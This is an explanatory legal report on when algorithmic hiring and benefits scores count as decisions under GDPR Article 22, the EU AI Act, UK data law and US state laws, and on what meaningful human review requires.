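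## European and British law: when a score counts as a decision

The law can treat a score as the decision even when the employer meant it only as advice. In the European Union this can make the practice illegal, and in the United Kingdom it creates duties towards everyone rejected on the basis of the score. A deployer (the employer or agency that uses the model) therefore has to work out early whether the law will treat its human reviewers as making the decision.

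Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions about people. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but the duties for systems used in hiring and public benefits do not start until December 2027. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and replaced its Article 22 in February 2026.

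### Article 22 and its three conditions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule against solely automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right, and the GDPR carried it over as Article 22.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), read the article's "right" not to be subject to such decisions as a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore break the rule even if no rejected applicant complains.

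The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The first condition is easy to meet. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly, so it can include a calculated probability. Even the order in which a system presents things may qualify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule out that an online platform's software makes a decision when it shows a user particular content, notably when the consequences can be serious.

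Hiring and benefits decisions usually meet the condition about effects too. Refusing a social benefit changes someone's legal position. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". A literal reading would let any employer escape the rule by having someone click "confirm", and regulators rejected it early. According to Rijo, the EDPB's predecessor wrote in its 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful. The ICO made the same point while the UK still applied the EU regulation. It wrote that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the model's recommendation, not routinely apply it, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

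If all three conditions hold, the deployer may make the decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

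Employers will mostly rely on the contract exception. The 2017 guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically. The exception is narrow because it covers only a volume of applications that people could not handle, not one that is merely expensive to handle.

The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person properly considers the case before the outcome takes effect. When a person reviews the case only afterwards, because the applicant objected, the decision was still automated and needed an exception, and the review is a safeguard. That review can't be a formality either. The ICO quotes EDPB guidance that the reviewer must have the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

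### When the score itself is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

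The makers of most advisory scores could say the same. But the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the probability, which SCHUFA had calculated automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, according to the German court that referred the case.

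The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Calling the score a "preparatory act" would have let both avoid Article 22. As a result of the ruling, a scoring company now needs its own exception to Article 22. The German court doubted that national law supplied one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

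The judgment sets no figure for "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how banks behave. Later courts will have to establish such facts themselves, and an overall agreement rate could mislead them. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 people with poor scores and 30 of 100 with good ones. Its staff depart from the score in 33 of 200 cases, about one in six, which looks like independent judgment. But 30 of those 33 departures are refusals of people with good scores. Someone with a poor score is almost always refused, which is the fact the CJEU treated as important.

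A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, though. As with lenient bail in Kentucky, some of the agreement between scores and decisions would have occurred anyway, because any sensible lender would refuse some borrowers with poor scores. The CJEU did not ask what the bank would have done without the score. A deployer would have some evidence of this if its staff had judged a sample of cases without seeing the score, but it is uncertain how much weight a court would give that evidence.

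In hiring, the judgment has the most effect when a vendor scores people for its own purposes and sells the results to many employers, as SCHUFA does with lenders. Often the vendor only processes applications on the employer's instructions. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. But the employer would still struggle to argue that the score is only preparation if it settles nearly every low-ranked application.

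### What a rejected person can find out

People who face an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this right in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

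A company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over a formula is not enough. The judges suggested that it might show how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell a rejected job applicant that the software gave her 54 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that a two-year gap in her employment lowered her score by nine points. She could then reply that she had spent those years caring for a parent, or that the dates were wrong.

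A company cannot cite trade secrets to refuse an explanation outright. According to Rijo, a company that invokes them must submit the material to the competent authority or court, which decides what the person may see. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The GDPR's duty to explain the logic behind a score is firm only where Article 22 applies, so an employer that describes its score as advisory also avoids explaining it. An applicant who suspects that the recruiter merely clicked "confirm" may need that explanation to show that she was entitled to it.

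### Uber, Ola and the evidence of a human review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had examined the cases first, but the court found that Uber had not shown this intervention to be much more than symbolic. One reason was that the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their work.

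The result depended on what Uber could prove. It had people in the process and could describe their job, but it didn't prove what they had contributed to these particular decisions. A deployer in the same position needs records of what the reviewer looked at and knew, and of what could have changed the outcome.

In related rulings on the same day, the court held that Uber drivers were entitled to information about automated ride allocation and pricing, and that drivers for its rival Ola were entitled to information about their fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam judges thus treated a score as a decision, even though a fraud probability doesn't close an account by itself.

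The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824.99 million over a similar practice. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority announced the fine on 21 August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority counted the temporary suspensions as well, because drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

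In November 2026, the EDPB chose recruitment using AI as the topic for national regulators' joint enforcement action in 2027, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, from the French regulator CNIL. Employers who have never documented their reviews have little time left to start.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would have made clear that a company may automate a decision under Article 22 even where a human could have made it. Business groups welcomed this as a clarification. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

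The change seems to have stalled. On 20 February 2026 the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the draft appears to drop the amendments to the structure of Article 22. A compromise text is not law, and negotiators can restore the amendments. Still, Rijo's account from October 2026 presents the original article as the rule in force, so deployers should work from the original wording.

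This proposal is easy to confuse with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate regulation that changed the AI Act and did become law.

### The AI Act: a human sign-off doesn't remove the duties

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, whereas the GDPR's test is whether a human really took part in the decision. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and selection, in particular software that analyses or filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers decisions on promotion and dismissal, and systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits or should lose them. A CV-scoring tool is on the list even if its score only informs the recruiter and does not bind her.

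Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to completed human work, checks for departures from past decision patterns, and tasks that only prepare for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format could probably qualify.

The Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well an applicant will suit a job is a clear example, so a fit score is high-risk even if the vendor calls its ranking "preparatory".

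*Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, a report from Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that legislators still require a provider that claims the exemption to register its system in an EU database. A deployer can check the database before buying the system.

### What developers must build and deployers must do

Article 14 applies mainly to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system.

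The article also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends a decision. The requirement is sensible, but it offers weak protection if developers only add an on-screen warning. A warning made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor how the system works and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when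 such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, including job applicants whose files a recruiter reads carefully.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how humans will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, including when they hire staff, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket hiring a cashier, is not covered.

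Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, which largely fixes the weakness in the GDPR, where an applicant may get an explanation only if the human review was a sham.

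### The new dates

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Some news articles from August 2026 still give the old date, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, warns that guidance from before 27 July is likely to be wrong. The guide lists eleven changes, none of them to the articles on oversight, deployers or explanation, so the content of those articles stays the same. An applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

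According to the *EU AI Act Update* (2026) from the international law firm Orrick, systems already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring tool from 2027 for years without meeting those requirements. But hiring software rarely stays unchanged for long, and vendors and regulators will probably disagree about which updates are substantial.

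Two changes relevant to human review already apply. Deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but must still take measures to support it. The Omnibus also broadened the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An employer may now have a lawful way to check whether its tool rejects people of one ethnic group too often, if the processing is strictly necessary and follows the safeguards, although the amendment does not require this check.

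### The United Kingdom: allowed, with safeguards

British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The definition comes from Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

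The larger change is in what the law requires once a score counts as a decision. An organisation in the EU needs an exception before it can automate a significant decision, whereas one in the UK generally does not. The UK organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they want it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's summary that a prohibition with exceptions has become "a right of challenge with safeguards".

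Two restrictions remain. Organisations may not automate a significant decision while relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes. And if the decision uses sensitive data, even in part, they need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Employers could overlook the second restriction, since CVs often contain such data. If an applicant lists work for a trade union or for a charity for people with her own illness, her CV contains sensitive data, and a model that reads the whole text may well use it.

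The same section of the Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A reviewer who could have stepped in but never did is enough to keep a decision out of that category, whereas for employers and ordinary public services, someone must have made a real contribution.

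*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, from the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, says that a reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and has to take account of the relevant data. The organisation should record how the human was involved.

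These criteria apply to each decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. If an employer checks 50 of 900 automated rejections, the other 850 people still got a solely automated decision. Reviewing a decision only after a complaint doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and staff look at a case only after a challenge, so the original decision is automated.

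The guidance excludes systems that simply apply a rule a human has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. It would probably also exclude the yes-or-no questions some employers ask about the right to work. A score for "resourcefulness" would still be covered, because the system evaluates the person. The distinction makes sense, but employers in the EU should be wary of relying on it, because Article 22 contains no such exception and the CJEU reads "decision" broadly.

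All this is still provisional. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also make regulations that specify which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The draft is the best available guide to how the regulator will interpret the law, but a court could interpret the law differently.

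### One CV score under three regimes

Suppose a company's policy is that a human makes every hiring decision, and it receives 1,000 applications for a job. A vendor's software reads the CVs and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. The recruiter sees all the applicants ranked by score and can open any CV. She reads the top 100 carefully, invites 10 people to interview and rejects the other 90. Then she selects the remaining 900, clicks "reject" and confirms. According to the log, this last step took 15 minutes, or one second per person.

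If the company is in the EU, the GDPR treats the applicants differently depending on their rank. The recruiter weighed the 90 applications against other evidence, so those rejections fall outside Article 22. She had the authority to change the outcome for the 900 but considered none of them, so their rejections are solely automated despite her click.

The company then needs an exception for the 900. It could argue that it had to sift automatically to reach a contract with someone. But at two minutes each, one recruiter could read those applications in 30 hours, within a working week, so automation was hardly necessary. The argument would be much stronger with 30,000 applications, which would take 1,000 hours. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who fears losing the job if she refuses does not choose freely. The company has probably broken the law in all 900 cases, even if every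 one of those applicants was unsuitable.

The AI Act treats the two groups alike. The tool evaluates candidates and profiles them, so it is high-risk for all 1,000, including the 10 who got an interview. If it came onto the market after 2 December 2027, the company must give the recruiter proper training, authority and support, tell applicants about the system and keep the logs. The log of those 15 minutes would be evidence that nobody was overseeing the tool. A rejected applicant, whether ranked 50th or 500th, could ask what part the score played if she thinks the decision harmed her fundamental rights.

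If the same company is in the UK, the 900 rejections are also solely automated. The ICO reached the same conclusion about the "red" candidates in its case study. But UK law lets the company continue if it adds the safeguards. It must tell the 900 candidates what happened and give each of them a way to object and reach a person who can reverse the rejection. It must also ensure that the model used no sensitive details from the CVs, or else meet the stricter conditions.

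| | GDPR | AI Act (Annex III duties from 2 December 2027) | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 rejected after a careful reading | Outside Article 22 | High-risk system, full duties | Outside Articles 22A to 22D |
| The 900 rejected in 15 minutes | Solely automated | High-risk system, full duties | Solely automated |
| May the company reject the 900 this way? | Only under an exception, which it probably lacks | Only with effective human oversight | Yes, with safeguards, unless the model used sensitive data |
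| What a rejected applicant can ask for | For the 900: the logic of the decision, and human intervention if an exception applies | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | For the 900: information, a chance to object and human intervention |

The company might promise a human review to anyone who asks. In the UK, that would meet much of what the law requires. In the EU, it would change little, because the company would still lack an exception for the original rejections. The company could instead pay for the 30 hours and have the recruiter read the 900 applications before she decides. If she really weighs them, the restrictions on automated decisions no longer apply in either place, but the company's duties under the AI Act remain.

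## United States law on scores in hiring and employment

Colorado's law may apply to an employer whose recruiter looks at the scores while she reads applications, even if she properly considers all 1,000 of them. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply in that case.

The United States has no national statute on automated decisions about job applicants. Federal laws on discrimination and credit reporting apply to scores much as they do to other hiring practices, and several states and New York City have added rules about the technology itself. These newer laws differ in how much a tool must influence a decision before they apply. California's privacy regulations cover a tool only if it replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's law covers one that has more than a trivial effect. New York City's law falls in between. An employer that hires in all three places can't determine its duties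 just from who made the final decision.

### Colorado's test of material influence

According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The bill replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination that had never taken effect, and it applies from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology broadly, to include any technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. But an employer has duties only if the technology materially influences a consequential decision, such as whom to hire or how much to pay them. The output must be more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor, and it must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking, scoring or recommending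 people, or by constraining the decision.

The reference to constraining covers software that filters applicants. If the software shows a recruiter only 100 of 1,000 applicants, it has constrained her choice, so the employer can't avoid the law by arguing that she never saw scores for the other 900.

The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. That could be a large gap, because a summary can influence a recruiter as much as a score can. Draft rules from August 2026 narrowed it by treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, which counts like a score. A summary stating that an applicant managed six people would presumably stay outside the law, but one that called her a weak communicator would not. A summary that left out her best answer would still be hard to bring under the law, because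 it need not express an opinion.

### Two readings of "trivial"

The Act leaves the state's attorney general to clarify what counts as material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for public comment in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not substantial, which may be the case when other factors played a significantly larger role.

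Suppose an employer gives an interview 80% of the weight and a fit score 20%. Standard 1 would cover the score. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the score isn't covered because the interview counts four times as much. But a score with a fifth of the weight can easily decide who gets the job. An applicant with 70 for the interview and a fit score of 90 totals 74, and beats one with 75 for the interview and a fit score of 50, who totals 70. Standard 1 seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis", since few people would call a factor trivial if it changed who was hired.

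Both standards presumed that a score mattered if it concerned the individual, the decision maker reviewed it or received material screened by it, and it was consistent with the outcome. They differed in the evidence an employer could use to rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, the relevant evidence was that the score could not have shaped the judgement, such as a recruiter having recorded her view before seeing the score or never having seen it. Under Standard 2, it was that someone with the authority and knowledge to decide had reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, employers using today's tools would find it easier to stay outside the law under Standard 2.

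The experiments on recruiters suggest that Standard 2 is too easy to meet. Wilson's participants could read every résumé, yet they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Because the candidates were equally qualified, each choice was consistent with the résumés. An employer could have shown nearly everything Standard 2 lists while a biased model decided who got interviews.

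### The rules Colorado adopted in November

The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, and the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter on recruitment, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have had material influence if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption no longer seems to require that the score and the outcome agree.

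In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top-ranked candidate without considering anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

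An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the authority and expertise to do so. It can also show that the decision maker had "the time reasonably necessary", which neither list in the August notice mentioned. This addition is useful because time is easier to check than independent judgment. An employer that logged 900 rejections in 15 minutes would have trouble proving that anyone considered those applications. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns that saying a human made the final decision does not by itself rebut the presumption.

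A decision that went against the score also counts as evidence in the employer's favor. This makes sense in an individual case, since a low score can hardly have caused someone to be hired. But an employer that encouraged overrides to build up such evidence would probably make worse decisions.

The presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether the employer discriminated. Many employers will probably have to assume that they are covered, because the Act requires them to notify people before using a covered tool, and at that point they can't know whether they'll have enough evidence to rebut the presumption for each decision. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough, so notifying people takes little effort.

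### What a rejected applicant in Colorado can get

Once a covered tool has materially influenced a rejection, the employer has to meet several deadlines.

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision, the tool's role and the applicant's rights | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information about the tool and its data | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
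| Complete the human review | 45 days |

The explanation has to be in plain language. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required specific reasons, so an employer could not simply cite its internal standards. If a model had inferred an applicant's social class from her past jobs and address, the employer would have had to tell her that. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* points out that an employer that could not explain how the tool influenced a decision would not comply with the draft. This would be a serious problem for a company whose vendor keeps its scoring method secret, although the Act protects trade secrets.

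The Act gives applicants the right to correct factual errors in their personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant who scored 54 because the software misread her employment dates could have the dates fixed. If the dates were right and she thought 54 was too low, she could instead ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

The Act defines meaningful human review more fully than most laws. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. She must not default to the model's output, and she needs enough information to understand its intended use, limitations and main factors. Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist with the review.

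Employers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 50 of 990 rejected applicants ask for a review and each takes half an hour, the reviews take 25 hours, only five hours less than it would take to read 900 unopened applications. An employer might therefore do better to read those applications before deciding, which could also help it rebut the presumption.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it. Employers have 60 days to correct a violation. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, reports that the Act divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers by fault, and voids contract clauses that shift that liability. So an employer can't rely on a vendor's promise to pay for the employer's own discrimination.

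### Objections from business and privacy groups

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections a few weeks before the rules were adopted. The Chamber supported Standard 2 but opposed presuming that a score had influenced the outcome whenever the two agreed. It argued that this confused correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool.

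The logic is sound, since Kentucky's judges would often have granted lenient bail without the recommendation. But only the employer has records of how it made the decision, so it is reasonable to expect the employer to produce them. The adopted rules seem to have dropped the requirement that the recruiter agree with the score. The Chamber may not like the result, because the presumption now applies even when the recruiter disagreed.

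The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as eligibility thresholds. That makes sense for a question about whether an applicant has the right to work. But a rule that rejects everyone with a fit score below 60 also applies a fixed threshold, even though a model produced the score, so a broad exclusion could exempt filters that reject applicants without any human consideration.

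The Chamber also objected to the interim draft's requirements that employers identify their data sources by name and give applicants their final score on request. It proposed disclosing categories instead, arguing that employers can't trace every source and that scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. It asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, an offer that would not bind him later.

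The Act requires a human reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to override the decision, to consider primary evidence, to understand the tool and not to default to its output. Crenshaw, for the Chamber, was wrong to claim that it requires only the training and the authority. The rules may still have added too much detail.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted a higher threshold for material influence. It cited California, whose privacy regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead urged stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October.

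Strictness has a good practical justification, because when an employer privately decides that its score was trivial, the applicant gets no explanation. She then has no reason to complain, and the attorney general may never hear of the case. Presuming that the score influenced the decision makes it harder for employers to exempt themselves this way.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the law in January

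xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) ordered on 27 April that xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under that law or any law that replaces it. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the motion is due by 17 December. But Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the deadline may fall later.

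The order also bars penalties and investigations for violations that occur up to 14 days after the injunction ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). This is more generous than a delay in enforcement. If the order covers the new Act and the court has not ruled by 5 January 2027, an employer that ignores its duties that day would be safe from the attorney general for that violation even if xAI eventually loses.

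It is less clear whether the protection extends to the new Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie and the Denver Gazette both described the April order as covering violations of the 2024 law, but Staney's December newsletter treats enforcement of the new Act as suspended too. That is plausible, because the case continues and the order allowed for a replacement law when setting the deadline for xAI's motion. An employer would still be taking a risk by relying on that protection, and the order does not change the Act's effective date.

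### California: three regimes with three thresholds

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They cover businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million and some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the regulations cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

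Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Analysing the score helps take a California employer outside the regulations, whereas in Colorado looking at the score is enough to raise the presumption. A record of careful review could help an employer in both states, but in Colorado the employer would use it to rebut a presumption that California doesn't have. A recruiter who rejects 900 applications without opening them fails the California test because she hasn't analysed anything.

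A business covered by the regulations must notify people before using the tool and give them access to information about how the tool reached its output. It must also either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It need not do either if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exemption gives employers a reason to test their tools.

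Separate rules from California's Civil Rights Council, issued under the state's employment discrimination law, took effect on 1 October 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they apply existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making". An advisory score is therefore covered even if a recruiter reads the file carefully. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested the tool for bias.

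The third regime concerns people who already have a job. Senate Bill 947, which became law on 30 September 2026, will bar employers from July 2027 from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system will have to corroborate its output. If a warehouse wants to dismiss a worker for a low productivity score, a manager's signature should not be enough, because it adds no evidence. A manager who checks the worker's shift records, however, might find that the scanner was broken for a week. The bill does not cover the ranking of job applicants.

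### New York City's law and its missing audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. The city interprets this phrase narrowly in its rules, so the law applies only when an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgement.

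An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% is therefore outside the law, although the score could decide many cases. If the employer split the interview into two criteria worth 30% each, the score would become the heaviest single factor and the law would apply, even though the score's influence had not changed. Since employers describe their own criteria, they can easily avoid triggering the law.

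A covered employer must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares groups using impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that only produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group scoring above the median.

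Using the median can hide a disparity among the highest-scoring applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the top 100 consists of 70 men and 30 women, and the recruiter reads only those applications, women are 0.43 times as likely as men to have their applications read. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and publish a figure that is of little use to applicants in judging their chances. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

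Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, which makes the law hard to enforce.

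The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, staff misdirected three quarters of them. Colorado could have similar problems because it also depends on a public authority to find violations, although its law presumes that a score mattered.

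### Illinois

Illinois has no comparable test of how much a score must influence a decision, so employers there have duties even when a recruiter reads applications carefully. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers must also notify people when they use AI for these purposes, and may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group.

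An older Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to collect and report data on applicants' race and ethnicity if they rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. If a manager also considers the recordings, the employer may not have to report this data, and the state would then know less about the tool's effects.

### Why a human sign-off does not answer disparate impact

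Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers employers with at least 15 employees. It prohibits both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An applicant claiming disparate impact must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less discriminatory effect.

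The law applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. The clearest precedent for a filter is *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court case. State employees had to pass a written test before managers would consider them for promotion. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then chose from those who had passed, promoting about 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person the test excluded.

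A recruiter who picks a balanced group of ten from a model's top 100 is in a similar position to the managers in Connecticut. Her choices don't help qualified applicants whom the model ranked 400th. If the ranking excluded one group disproportionately, the employer still has to justify the ranking.

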